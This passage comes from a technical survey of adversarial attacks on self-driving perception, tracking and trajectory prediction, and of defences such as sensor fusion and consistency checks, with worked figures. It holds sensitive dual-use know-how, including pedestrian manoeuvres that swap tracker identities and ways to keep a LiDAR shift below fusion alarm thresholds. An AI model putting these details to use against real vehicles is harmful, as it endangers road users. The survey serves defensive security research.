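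The results don't include a rate of hard braking for the same scenes with an ordinary paint job. The closest substitute is a pattern optimised without the move term. It displaced the final box by only 0.12 metres, but the planners still braked hard in 16% and 23% of scenarios. The small displacement may have caused some of this braking, and some may have happened anyway. If most of it would have happened anyway, the camouflage accounts for about 40 percentage points of hard braking, which is still a large effect.

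In another example, the victim vehicle is about to overtake a vehicle that is preparing to turn right. The pattern shifts the other vehicle's detected box to the left by 0.42, 0.77 and 1.16 metres in successive frames. If the frames are half a second apart, like the annotated frames of nuScenes, this gives a false sideways speed of about 0.7 metres per second. The forecast path comes within 5 centimetres of the victim vehicle's original plan, and the planner gives up overtaking. An attacker might want this in order to stay in front. This is a single case, and the success rates count only hard braking, not abandoned overtaking.

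It is less certain that the viewing angle is the main cause. Scenarios with a larger change of angle produced larger displacements, and selecting for them helped. But the angle changes most when a vehicle is close, and a close vehicle also fills more of the image. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that such factors are correlated in recorded traffic. Rendering the same vehicle at a fixed distance and varying only the angle could isolate the angle's effect.

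They also found that the attack was stronger at low relative speed. This weakens their example of a parked vehicle that makes passing cars brake, because the relative speed there is the passing car's full speed. Two vehicles travelling in the same direction seem to suit the attacker better.

### What the camouflage attacker has to know

The attack depends heavily on knowledge of the detector. Patterns optimised for one detector displaced that detector's final box by 0.43 to 0.68 metres on average. On a different detector, the best pattern displaced the box by 0.13 metres, and some moved it slightly the wrong way. Ju and colleagues say an attacker without white-box access could optimise a pattern on a substitute detector, but their results suggest that this would rarely work. Patterns transferred better between vehicles. An SUV's pattern fitted to a sedan, or the reverse, still displaced the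 final box by about 0.35 metres.

They also state that the attacker needs no knowledge of the tracker, predictor or planner, but the way they choose the direction u and the step s may contradict this. They try different combinations, generate the false forecast that each would cause, and keep the combination that produces the largest planning error. This search uses a downstream pipeline, and they do not specify whose. The claim is reasonable if the pipeline is a substitute, but if it is the one that later scores the attack, the attacker has information that the threat model rules out.

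The difference may be small in practice, because the method averages the direction and step over a whole group of scenarios, and an attacker could guess that the vehicle should seem to drift towards the victim vehicle's lane. Running the attack with that guess and a fixed step would show how much the search contributes.

Nobody has tried the camouflage on a real vehicle. The researchers rendered it onto recorded images, so the experiments leave out printing errors, dirt and reflections, and the planner's braking could not change what the cameras recorded next. They suggest sensor fusion, consistency checks and adversarial pattern detection as defences, but did not test them.

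### Swapping identities by walking

Trackers can also confuse pedestrians, much as the tracker in the earlier example confused a parked van with a passing car although every box was correct. Wang and colleagues designed an attack called AdvTraj, in which the attacker only has to move in a certain way near another person to make the tracker give that person the attacker's identity.

The attack exploits the fact that a tracker matches boxes to tracks by minimising the total distance, not the distance for each object. With attacker A and target person B, the tracker compares:

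```
correct   distance(A, track A) + distance(B, track B)
swapped   distance(A, track B) + distance(B, track A)
```

Suppose B is walking in a straight line and is now at 0 metres, slightly ahead of the −0.2 metres that the tracker predicted. The attacker, A, has been running up from behind, so the tracker predicts that A will be at 0.6 metres, but A stops abruptly at −0.4. The correct matching has a total distance of 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres. The swapped matching has a total of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 metres, so the tracker selects it. (Real trackers usually compare how much the boxes overlap, but the principle is the same.) If B had been exactly where the tracker predicted, both totals would have been 1.0 metre, so the attacker also relies on a small error in B's track.

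An attacker with a computer can calculate the best next step in every frame. Wang and colleagues derived two simple manoeuvres for attackers without one. The attacker either runs up behind the target and suddenly slows down, as in the example, or waits ahead and speeds up as the target passes.

They tested the calculated paths in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the simple manoeuvres with real people. The table shows the results for people walking across the view of a stopped car. The figures in brackets are the rates of mistaken identity when two people crossed paths without an attack.

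| Tracker | Calculated path, simulation | Real people, similar clothes | Real people, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (15%) | 37.5% (16%) | 37.5% (16%) |
| ByteTrack | 45% (16%) | 37.5% (16%) | 32.5% (16%) |
| OC-SORT | 69% (15%) | 35% (10%) | 40% (12%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 74% (15%) | 30% (12%) | 32.5% (8%) |
| BoT-SORT | 78% (12%) | 37.5% (10%) | 17.5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 77% (6%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

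The attacker knew only SORT in detail, so the other simulation results show how well the attack transfers to unfamiliar trackers. It transfers much better than the camouflage does, probably because these trackers share the same basic design. However, the simulation favoured the attacker because it supplied perfect boxes even when one person hid the other, and both people looked the same. The real-world figures also use a looser criterion, counting a transfer of identity in either direction.

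StrongSORT resisted every manoeuvre by a real person in this setting, but the calculated paths fooled it in 77% of simulations, so testing a defence only against simple attacks can overstate its strength. Wang and colleagues suggest that its adaptive filter and its smoothing over short gaps explain the resistance, but they compared whole trackers, so they cannot isolate the cause. They also recommend using depth measurements, for example from LiDAR, to separate people who overlap in the image, but they did not test this. Comparing clothing helped BoT-SORT, which was less than half as vulnerable when the two people dressed differently.

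Wang and colleagues measured identity swaps but did not run a trajectory predictor. They illustrate how a swap could make a pedestrian walking alongside the road appear to be walking into it. The effect on a forecast might well be modest, because the swap only works when the attacker is very close to the target and moving in the same direction. The target's history would then contain a jump of less than a metre and a few states at the wrong speed. A running attacker's history could still make a slow walker seem to hurry, at least until new boxes correct the speed.

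### Trackers with a learned memory

Newer trackers represent each object by a query, a list of numbers that encodes its appearance and movement. A neural network updates all the queries with each new image, without a Kalman filter or a separate matching step. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this design. The tracker can carry only a fixed number of queries from one frame to the next. Each query also depends on its own previous version, so an error can persist after the image has returned to normal.

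Their attack, FADE, has a version for each weakness. Query flooding creates false objects that resemble known ones, which take up the available places and push out real tracks. Memory corruption makes an object's query as different as possible from its query in the previous frame and shrinks the query's values towards zero, so the network can no longer connect the object with its past. Both versions slightly alter the image pixels and need white-box access.

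The researchers tested five trackers on street videos of pedestrians, MOT17 and the more crowded MOT20. They used HOTA, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it maintains their identities. On MOT20 the scores were:

| Tracker | No attack | Track hijacking | Simple false detections | Query flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 40 |
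| MOTRv2 | 60 | 58 | 29 | 30 | 57 |
| MeMOTR | 70 | 57 | 63 | 58 | 38 |
| Samba | 62 | 55 | 60 | 47 | 55 |
| CO-MOT | 64 | 58 | 33 | 33 | 49 |

The hijacking column shows results for the method of Jia and colleagues. It had little effect on MOTRv2, as expected, because it targets a filter that the tracker no longer has, but it lowered the other scores by 6 to 12 points. Memory corruption was by far the most effective attack on MeMOTR, which stores a long-term memory of each object. On MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, query flooding was no more effective than an older attack that uses simple false detections, which weakens the case that query flooding needs its more elaborate steps.

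In one example, an attack on a single frame made MeMOTR lose every pedestrian, and it began tracking people again 15 frames later. At 30 frames per second, that would be half a second without tracks. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated interference with the camera itself, in which sound blurs the image or electromagnetic signals add coloured stripes. This lowered the scores by 5 to 19 points on MOT20. They calibrated the simulation with published measurements from real cameras but did not test this interference on one. Computing an attack also took about three seconds per frame, which is too slow to respond to live video.

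The FADE experiments, like those for AdvTraj, measured only tracking. A lost track leaves the predictor without a usable history, which could hide a real movement, as the resets did in Tempe. The results do not show that FADE can create a chosen false movement. An attacker might also flood a tracker only to slow it down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks, which can cause harm through delay alone.

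### False positions in shared data

In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio so each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. They can share raw point clouds, which takes a lot of bandwidth, or bounding boxes, which loses detail. The usual compromise is to share features, the intermediate values that a detector's neural network computes from a point cloud. The receiving vehicle combines them with its own features and detects objects in the result.

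*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack by a vehicle that shares perception data with others. The vehicle has a valid identity, so authentication does not stop it. The attacker knows the perception model, typically because its own car runs a copy, but not the victim vehicle's tracker, predictor or planner.

The attacker computes the features that a nearby target vehicle would produce if it were slightly to one side, and sends those instead of the true ones. Other vehicles, including the victim, still contribute features for the target's true position, so the attacker amplifies the false features until they outweigh the true ones. A small neural network makes further corrections. The computation takes 36 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a system that updates ten times a second.

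In each of three frames, the attacker observes the traffic, predicts how the scene will develop, plans the remaining false positions and sends the next one. Each false position must be within 0.5 metres of the true one. In a move-in attack, the target vehicle seems to drift into the victim vehicle's lane, and the victim vehicle brakes unnecessarily. A move-out attack makes a real obstacle seem to be out of the way.

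The researchers first ran the move-in attack on recorded scenes and counted a case as dangerous if the forecast brought the target vehicle within 3 metres of the victim vehicle:

| Dataset | Attacker knows the predictor | Attacker can only query it | Attacker uses a different predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V (simulated) | 25–46% | 19–28% | 38–50% |
| V2X-Real (real vehicles) | 11% | 7% | 9% |

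The ranges cover three perception models. The abstract's "up to 50%" is therefore for simulated data, and the rate with real sensor data was at most 11%, or five of 45 cases. The vehicles in the real scenes were also further apart without an attack, with a predicted minimum distance that averaged about 7 metres, compared with about 4.6 in the simulated scenes. The attacks reduced this average by less than a metre in both datasets, so many of the dangerous cases were probably already close to the threshold before the attack.

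The attacker did not need to know which predictor the victim vehicle used. On two of the three models, attacks planned on the predictor GRIP++ were dangerous more often when the victim used Trajectron++ than when it used GRIP++, apparently because Trajectron++ amplifies errors in the history more. In a single-frame test, the attack also transferred to a victim with a different type of perception network. It moved the box close to the intended position in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73% when both vehicles used the same type. Every vehicle has to interpret the shared features in the same way, which seems to let the attacker target models it does not know.

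Large forecast errors again did not always create danger. In one failed attack, the forecast was wrong by 6.6 metres on average, but the false path curved away from the victim vehicle. In another, the tracker's filter removed almost all of the shift.

### Braking and crashing in simulation

The researchers then tested the attack in CARLA on a vehicle that perceived, planned and drove continuously. This addressed a limitation of the cardboard experiments, in which the planner reacted to a recording. The move-in attack caused unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. On average, the car lost 11.7 kilometres per hour, about half its speed, within a second.

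For the move-out attack, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the victim vehicle's lane. The victim vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 cases, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6 seconds. Two of the published examples end in a simulated crash, at 12.3 and 13.5 kilometres per hour.

The tests were limited because the car was travelling at little more than 20 kilometres per hour, its planner was a simple adaptive cruise control, and 22 runs are too few for precise rates. The researchers also report that the car did not always brake again when they repeated a run on a road where their search had found a successful attack. In some failed cases, the false vehicle never came close enough for the planner to react. In another, the attack altered only every other frame, and the obstacle reappeared in the lane in the unaltered frames.

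Even so, this is the most complete evidence so far that small false movements can pass through tracking and prediction and change how a car drives. Unlike in the other indirect attacks, the victim vehicle often has correct data of its own, which the false features outweigh. The target vehicle is usually within 10 metres, and the victim vehicle's LiDAR can often measure its position correctly.

### Detecting a half-metre shift

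Existing defences for collaborative perception are designed to detect much larger changes, such as an invented or missing vehicle. CAD compares which areas different vehicles report as occupied. When a 4-metre car shifts by half a metre, most of the old and new areas overlap, so the reports differ little. LUCIA measures how much each vehicle's features differ from the others', averaged over the whole map, and gives outliers less weight. The map has about 140,000 locations and the attack changes about 50, so the difference almost disappears in the average.

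The researchers set each defence to raise a false alarm in 5% of normal cases. At that setting, CAD detected 5–13% of the move-in attacks. LUCIA and MADE, which also examines features, detected about 4–9%, hardly better than the 5% that flagging cases at random would detect.

Their own defence, PoseGuard, first selects objects whose forecast paths come close to the victim vehicle's plan. Among these, it looks for objects whose position differs between the victim vehicle's own sensor data and the combined data. It then compares each vehicle's features in the small area around the object, where the false values stand out. PoseGuard detected 58–84% of the move-in attacks on OPV2V and 49–53% on V2X-Real. It also raised an alarm in all 22 CARLA runs.

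These rates depend on the attacker amplifying the false features. In tests of single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the researchers also tried the attack without amplification or the correcting network:

| Model and dataset | Plain attack: box moved | Plain attack: detected | Full attack: box moved | Full attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 42% | 9% | 75% | 96% |
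| V2VNet, OPV2V | 68% | 15% | 94% | 99% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 62% | 10% | 93% | 98% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 58% | 9% | 76% | 81% |

An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could leave out the amplification. On the real data, this would lower the success rate from 76% to 58% but the detection rate from 81% to 9%. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and stealth, which seems too favourable to the defence when the attacker loses so little effectiveness. PoseGuard still needs an adaptive test in which the unamplified attack runs over several frames. The researchers did not run one, so the attack may prove too imprecise to build a convincing false movement.

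False alarms could also be a problem. If the 5% rate applied separately to every frame, a car that updates ten times a second would have a false alarm about every two seconds for each object it checks. The comparison with the car's own sensors should remove many of these, but the single-frame tests did not include it. The researchers also leave open what the car should do after an alarm. It could ignore shared data about any object that its own sensors cover well. This would remove much of the attacker's influence over nearby vehicles, but the car would have to judge reliably when its own view is good enough, and it would still have to trust others about objects it cannot see.

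## Sensor fusion as a defence

A car with several kinds of sensor can check one against another without relying on data from other vehicles. Sensor fusion combines camera images, LiDAR scans and radar returns into one description of the surroundings. Its main purpose is accuracy, since a camera captures colour and texture, LiDAR measures shape and distance, and radar still works in darkness, rain and fog. Fusion can also limit the effect of an attack on a single sensor if the software gives the other sensors enough weight or detects that the sensors disagree.

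*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes cameras, LiDAR and radar as the relatively standard combination for self-driving road vehicles, and adds that many developers prefer cameras for their lower cost. A car with only cameras can still compare their views, but a pattern that deceives one camera may well deceive another.

### Raw data, features and finished detections

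Software can combine two sensors at three different stages:

```
raw data      detect( combine( image, point cloud ) )
features      detect( combine( encode(image), encode(point cloud) ) )
detections    combine( detect(image), detect(point cloud) )
```

Researchers usually call these early, mid-level and late fusion, but they don't all define the categories the same way. For instance, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies one network as late fusion although the network merges features.

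With raw-data fusion, the software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image and runs one detector on the result. Before running the detector, it could check whether the points that outline a car fall on the car's pixels. The detector then outputs a single box for the car, with no record of what each sensor contributed. Feature fusion also makes it hard to compare the sensors. Each sensor has its own neural network, but the networks output long lists of numbers, and a difference between two such lists is hard to convert into metres.

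Only the third kind provides two boxes that the software can subtract from each other. The software must first check whether both boxes belong to the same car. One method projects the LiDAR box onto the image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software treats them as one object.

This test can miss the shifts that matter for a forecast. Suppose the parked car is 1.8 metres wide, the victim vehicle sees it from behind, and the threshold is 50%. If the LiDAR box is 0.5 metres too far to the side, the overlap is still 57%, so the boxes match and the test misses the error. At 0.9 metres the overlap falls to 33%, and the software may treat the boxes as two cars. If the LiDAR box is instead 0.9 metres too far away, the two boxes look almost the same in the image.

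### The case for fusion

The cardboard attack adds LiDAR points beside a parked car, but a camera detector may still put the car in the right place. The camouflage pattern changes the car's paintwork but not its shape, so LiDAR may still locate it correctly. To deceive a self-driving car that uses both sensors well, an attacker must cause camera and LiDAR errors in the same direction at the same time. An attack on the forecast must also make these errors grow together over several frames.

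In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues concluded from existing benchmarks that fusion makes single-sensor attacks harder. They also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 detection or localisation attacks against a system with fusion. Most published success rates therefore apply to cars without this protection.

The cardboard attack has not been tested against sensor fusion. Lou and colleagues ran it on a LiDAR-only system and only argue that an attacker could extend it. They propose varying the objects' shape and surface texture as well as their positions, recording how the boxes from both sensors move, and then running the same two-stage search. This is plausible, partly because texture mainly affects the camera while shape affects both sensors, so the attacker could adjust the camera error with little effect on the LiDAR error. But Lou and colleagues do not show that objects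 beside a car can shift its camera box far enough.

### A shift that raises no alarm

Suppose the LiDAR reports the parked car 0.9 metres too close to the victim vehicle's lane, and the camera reports no shift. The LiDAR's normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the camera's 0.5 metres. A common way to combine two such measurements is precision weighting, which weights each one by the inverse of its squared standard deviation:

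```
weights          LiDAR 1 / 0.1² = 100      camera 1 / 0.5² = 4
fused position   (100 × 0.9 + 4 × 0) / 104        = 0.87 m
disagreement     (0.9 − 0)² / (0.1² + 0.5²)       = 3.1
alarm            if disagreement > 3.84
```

The correct camera measurement moves the result by only 3 centimetres. The weights reflect each sensor's normal accuracy, so they favour the more accurate sensor even when it has been attacked.

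The disagreement statistic compares the gap between the sensors' readings with the gap that their usual errors would produce. If those errors are normally distributed, the statistic stays below 3.84 in 95% of ordinary cases. Here it is 3.1, so an alarm set at 3.84 would not go off.

A more precise camera changes this quickly:

| Camera's standard deviation | Fused position | Disagreement | Alarm? |
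|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.87 m | 3.1 | No |
| 0.3 m | 0.81 m | 8.1 | Yes |
| 0.2 m | 0.72 m | 16.2 | Yes |
| 0.1 m | 0.45 m | 40.5 | Yes |

A second sensor is much better at detecting the error than at correcting it. The alarm starts at a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres. The fused position improves much more slowly as the second sensor becomes more precise, and it still has half the error when the two sensors are equally precise.

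For a sideways shift, 0.5 metres is probably too pessimistic. Cameras measure direction well but distance poorly. At a range of 15 metres, a sideways shift of 0.9 metres changes the direction to the car by more than 3 degrees, which a camera should detect easily. The same shift along the line of sight would be much harder to detect.

The software can also combine evidence from several frames. If the shift stays at 0.9 metres and the errors in successive frames are independent, averaging two frames doubles the statistic to 6.2, which is enough for an alarm. But camera errors often persist from one frame to the next. In the extreme case where the camera's error is identical in every frame, averaging reduces only the LiDAR noise, and the statistic never exceeds 3.24.

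An attack on the forecast is more likely to use a drift than a constant shift. In the earlier filter example, the box moved by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres over three frames, half a second apart. With the first camera, fusion and the disagreement test would give:

| Frame | Fused box error | Disagreement, this frame | Disagreement, average so far | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 m | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 m |
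| 2 | 0.77 m | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 m |
| 3 | 1.15 m | 5.5 | 7.4 | 2.5 m |

In that example, the forecast wrongly places the parked car in the victim vehicle's path once the forecast error exceeds 1.2 metres. This happens in the second frame, but the alarm sounds in the third, half a second too late to stop the first false forecast. If the camera standard deviation were 0.3 metres, the alarm would sound in the second frame.

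False alarms limit how sensitive the test can be. A car that compares 20 objects ten times a second at the 95% threshold would have about ten false alarms every second. A threshold of 10.8, which ordinary errors exceed once in a thousand comparisons, would reduce this to one every five seconds. But at that threshold, none of the three frames of the drift would trigger an alarm, even with averaging.

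The attacker can make the error in the second sensor much smaller than the error in the first. With a camera standard deviation of 0.3 metres, moving the camera's box by 0.3 metres in the same direction as the LiDAR's would lower the disagreement from 8.1 to 3.6, just below the usual threshold. The camouflage pattern moved camera boxes by about half a metre. The attacker still has to coordinate the two errors, because a shift in the wrong direction would make the attack easier to detect.

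### Objects and signals that deceive several sensors

A single object can mislead more than one sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack from *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), in which a physical object disturbs both sensors so that the car fails to detect the object. Khan, Islam and Hasan report that in 2024 Zhu and colleagues used objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously and get past redundancy checks.

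These attacks show that an attacker can deceive several sensors at once. They are weaker evidence that an attacker can manipulate trajectory forecasts in the same way. An attacker can hide an object by making both detectors miss it, regardless of how each one fails. To fake a movement, the attacker has to keep the object visible to both detectors and make their bounding boxes move together.

An attacker can sometimes get past camera-LiDAR fusion by spoofing only the LiDAR. A camera image fixes an object's direction much better than its distance, so a box around the object in the image is consistent with any position in a widening wedge of space behind the box. The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues introduced in 2022, places false LiDAR points within this wedge, so the false distance appears consistent with the camera image. This could help an attacker make a car ahead seem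 to slow down, but it would not help make the car seem to drift sideways.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated an attack on a system that fuses raw camera and LiDAR data. The attack would project infrared light to make the camera detect a nonexistent object, and inject LiDAR signals to produce matching points in the same place. Khan built no hardware and inserted the image patches and points directly into the sensor data. The result shows that fusion can accept two false signals if they agree. It does not show whether someone at the roadside could aim and synchronise the two sources at a moving car, which is probably the harder question.

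### Data from different moments

Fusion also depends on timing, because an image and a LiDAR scan describe the same scene only if the sensors recorded them at almost the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called DejaVu that falsifies when the images and scans were recorded, without changing the images or scans themselves.

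The software normally pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, as long as the gap is small enough (0.1 seconds on the researchers' test network). DejaVu makes an old scan look recent, so the software pairs it with a newer image. The attacker can do this by disrupting the car's clocks, altering the timestamps, or posing as a sensor and resending old data. All of these require access to the car's internal network, for example through its diagnostic port or a compromised software update, whereas an attacker who leaves cardboard at the roadside needs no such access.

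Delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced average precision for cars from 84 to 10 with the detector MVXNet and from 89 to 31 with BEVFusion. Delaying the camera instead had almost no effect on MVXNet and reduced BEVFusion's average precision by about 7%. Although both detectors combine the two sensors, they rely much more on the LiDAR.

The tracker in the same study depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay reduced its tracking accuracy by 73%. When the researchers delayed both sensors, the result depended on the pattern of the delay:

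| Delay of camera and LiDAR | Loss of tracking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant, five frames for both | 1.4% |
| Random, up to five frames | 60.5% |

If the images and scans are delayed by the same constant amount, they still match and arrive in the right order, but random delays disrupt both. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second, and the tracker should receive its positions every tenth of a second as 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. If the second and third positions are swapped, the car seems to move forward at 20 metres per second, reverse at 10, and then move forward at 20 again. A predictor could hardly forecast the car's path from such a history.

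The 1.4% does not mean that a constant delay is safe. At ten frames per second, a five-frame delay lasts half a second, in which the car in this example travels 5 metres. Its history would have the right shape but end in the wrong place, and the planner would receive a forecast that starts half a second late.

Delayed scans could also make a parked car appear to move. If the victim vehicle drives at 8 metres per second and its software treats a scan that is one frame (0.1 seconds) old as current, the parked car appears 0.8 metres further ahead than it is. This offset stays the same under a constant delay, so the car appears to move along the road only if the delay changes. This is only a calculation, because Shahriar and colleagues measured detection and tracking but not forecasts.

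The DejaVu paper tests the attack's effect on driving, using the Autoware software in a simulator. In one run, old LiDAR data caused the car to miss an oncoming truck and collide with it head-on. In another, the car braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The simulated car had three LiDARs and used its camera only for traffic lights, so these results show the danger of stale data more than a failure of camera–LiDAR fusion. The researchers have not tried DejaVu on a real car.

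### Learning what agreement looks like

To detect DejaVu, Shahriar and colleagues trained a network to convert images and LiDAR scans into a common format, in which data from the same moment should look similar. Their detector compares each of three successive images with each of three successive scans and flags patterns of similarity that differ from those in normal driving.

They tested it on nuScenes and on KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Germany, and report its performance as the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. A score of 0.5 would be pure chance and 1 would be perfect:

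| Dataset | Constant delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| nuScenes | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The detector does worse on random delays, the kind that did far more damage to tracking when both sensors were delayed. The scores also don't show how many false alarms a driver would get at a useful setting. Shahriar and colleagues warn that the detector might not generalise to new driving conditions or to an attacker who adapts to it.

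Comparing two sensors cannot reveal an error they share. If an attacker delayed both streams by the same amount, every image would still match its scan. To detect the delay, the car would need a reference outside the pair, such as a secure clock or its own motion sensors. Shahriar and colleagues recommend both but built only the similarity detector.

The detector also seems unlikely to notice a parked car that appears half a metre out of place, because cardboard changes a few points near one vehicle, whereas a wrong timestamp affects every moving object in a scan. The defences for shared perception data had trouble with a similar small, local change when they averaged over the whole scene.

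### A second sensor that hardly counts

Zhou and colleagues tested five models that combine cameras with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They used eight ways of degrading the camera image, including blur and an extra lens, and three ways of falsifying the radar data. They attacked one sensor at a time and did not aim for any particular error.

The camera attacks did much more damage than the radar attacks. Strong vertical blur reduced the average precision of both object detectors by about 25% and increased the distance error of one of the other models fivefold. Making the radar distances wrong by 200% reduced the detectors' average precision by only 4% and 8%, and removing 70% of the radar points reduced it by about 3%.

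Zhou and colleagues attribute the radar results mainly to the models' heavy dependence on the camera. This dependence limits the harm from false radar data, but it also limits how much correct radar data can help. The detectors typically use the image to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. This filter removes many false radar points, but it could also remove true ones. If an attack moves the box proposed from the image, the radar points at the car's real position may no longer fit, and the software may discard them.

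MVXNet has the opposite imbalance, with LiDAR dominating the result. The number of sensors on a car is therefore a poor measure of its protection. A better test is to falsify each sensor's data in turn and measure how far the final box moves. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking for conflicts between sensors and adjusting the weights while driving, but did not test these methods.

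### What radar can reveal about movement

Cameras and LiDAR usually infer movement from changes between frames, and a drifting box corrupts this step. Radar can directly measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from the sensor, because that movement changes the frequency of the returning radio waves (the Doppler shift). *RaMOD* (2026), a method for detecting moving objects with radar, uses this difference between sensors, though it aims to improve perception, not security.

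A radar check could therefore expose a parked car's false movement. But Doppler radar measures only the part of the speed that lies along the line between the sensor and the object. Suppose false boxes make the parked car appear to drift sideways towards the lane at 0.8 metres per second. With the car 3 metres to the side, the radar should measure the following speeds if the drift were real:

| False movement | Car's distance ahead | Speed along the line of sight |
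|---|---|---|
| Sideways into the lane | 15 m | 0.16 m/s |
| Sideways into the lane | 5 m | 0.41 m/s |
| Forwards along the road | 15 m | 0.78 m/s |

At 15 metres, the radar would have to subtract the victim vehicle's own movement and then distinguish 0.16 metres per second from zero. If the vehicle drives at 5 metres per second, a 2% error in its measured speed is 0.1 metres per second. The check is therefore weak against a sideways drift well ahead of the car, which is a natural choice for this attack, and much stronger when a parked car seems to be driving off along the road. It also does not measure heading directly, and cardboard can drastically change the apparent heading.

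Cameras and radar could complement each other well, since cameras are best at detecting sideways movement and radar is best at detecting movement along the line of sight. Radar would be useful against the frustum attack, in which the false distance is consistent with the camera image.

An attacker can falsify radar too. Zhang and colleagues list attacks that transmit imitation radar signals, as well as physical patches that change the range, angle or speed a radar measures. An attacker who uses cardboard would also need one of these, and the false speed it produces would have to match the false movement in the LiDAR boxes.

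### No test against an attack on prediction

No published study has tested any of the camera, LiDAR and radar defences described here, including the use of radar velocity, against an attack aimed at the forecast. Shahriar and colleagues tested their detector against delayed data. Zhou and colleagues measured the robustness of existing models and proposed defences for later work. PoseGuard, from the study of shared perception data, was tested against an attack on forecasts, but it compares a vehicle's own data with data from other vehicles, not one kind of sensor with another.

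A first test could take fairly little work, because the nuScenes recordings contain camera, LiDAR and radar data for the kind of scene that Lou and colleagues attacked. Researchers could add the false LiDAR points, leave the other sensors unchanged, and measure how often a fusion system still forecasts that the parked car will pull out. That would show how much fusion protects against an attacker who does not try to evade it. Testing an adaptive attack would take more work, because the simulated objects would also have to look realistic in the camera images.

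### What the car should do when sensors disagree

An alarm does not show which sensor is wrong. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of attacks that use mirrors to create false LiDAR objects, proposes a monitor for conflicts between LiDAR and other sensors but warns against treating every conflict as an attack. In poor light, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly, and the software would then ignore the obstacle. The study also suggests a thermal camera, which would record only the background temperature where a mirror has created a false object. A thermal camera is less useful for the parked car, which is real and may be no warmer than the street.

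A third sensor allows a majority vote, though bad weather or darkness can disable one of the three. The software could also use whichever measurement shows the parked car standing still. This would defeat a false pull-out, but an attacker could then hide a real one by corrupting a single sensor. If the software instead always assumed the more dangerous possibility, it would brake for the false pull-out, as the attacker intended.

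Slowing down gently while collecting a few more frames seems the best compromise when there is enough room. It does little harm if the alarm is false, avoids the hard braking that makes the attack dangerous, and allows time for a single odd measurement to disappear. At close range the car may not have time to collect those frames, and the planner would have to act before it can determine which sensor is correct.

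## Checking tracks for consistency

An autonomous car can check a track for signs of an attack even when no second sensor can confirm it. A false history may contain a movement that no car could make, or one that does not fit the type of object the detector reports. The LiDAR points on a parked car may also stay still while its bounding box moves. Researchers have built checks for all of these signs, but designed most of them for other attacks, such as making a car look like a pedestrian. This largely explains why the checks do poorly against false forecasts.

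### Turning faster than a car can

Lou and colleagues propose a check on heading as a defence against their own cardboard attack. It looks for sudden changes of heading, such as the near-reversals that the cardboard caused, because a real car cannot turn that fast. In the bicycle model, a car's heading changes only while it is rolling, and the sharpest possible turn depends on the steering angle and the wheelbase (the distance between the axles):

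```
largest heading change = speed × frame interval × tan(maximum steering angle) / wheelbase
```

The check compares every heading change between consecutive frames with this limit. If at least two changes exceed it, the software labels the scene as attacked. It then replaces the suspicious states with the bicycle model's predictions from the preceding states.

In a test on 400 attacked scenes, the check flagged 178, or 44.5%. It had this effect on the attack across all 400:

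| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| CR | 40% | 25% |
| PRE | 1.51 m | 1.15 m |
| ATD | 5.45 m | 6.03 m |

The number of phantom collisions therefore fell by about 60, from 160 to 100. If they were equally common in flagged and unflagged scenes, about 71 of the 178 flagged scenes had one before the states were replaced, so replacing the states seems to prevent most phantom collisions in flagged scenes. The 222 scenes that the check does not flag are a larger problem.

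Lou and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for scenes without an attack. This is a serious gap because the limit for a parked car is close to zero. If ordinary noise moves the box by 5 centimetres between frames, the limit is less than 2 degrees, and a detector whose heading estimate varies by 3 degrees would repeatedly exceed it. A usable version would need to tolerate noise, which would also let more attacks through.

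### How a false movement loosens the limit

The formula uses a speed that the attack may already have falsified. Lou and colleagues set the wheelbase at 2.5 metres and the maximum steering angle at 1 radian. A parked car has a speed of zero, so the check should permit no heading change. But if false boxes shift the car by 1 metre in half a second, its apparent speed is 2 metres per second, and the limit rises to 2 × 0.5 × tan(1) / 2.5 = 0.62 radians, or about 36 degrees.

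| False movement in half a second | Apparent speed | Permitted heading change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s | 0° |
| 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | 2° |
| 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s | 14° |
| 1 m | 2 m/s | 36° |
| 1.6 m | 3.2 m/s | 57° |

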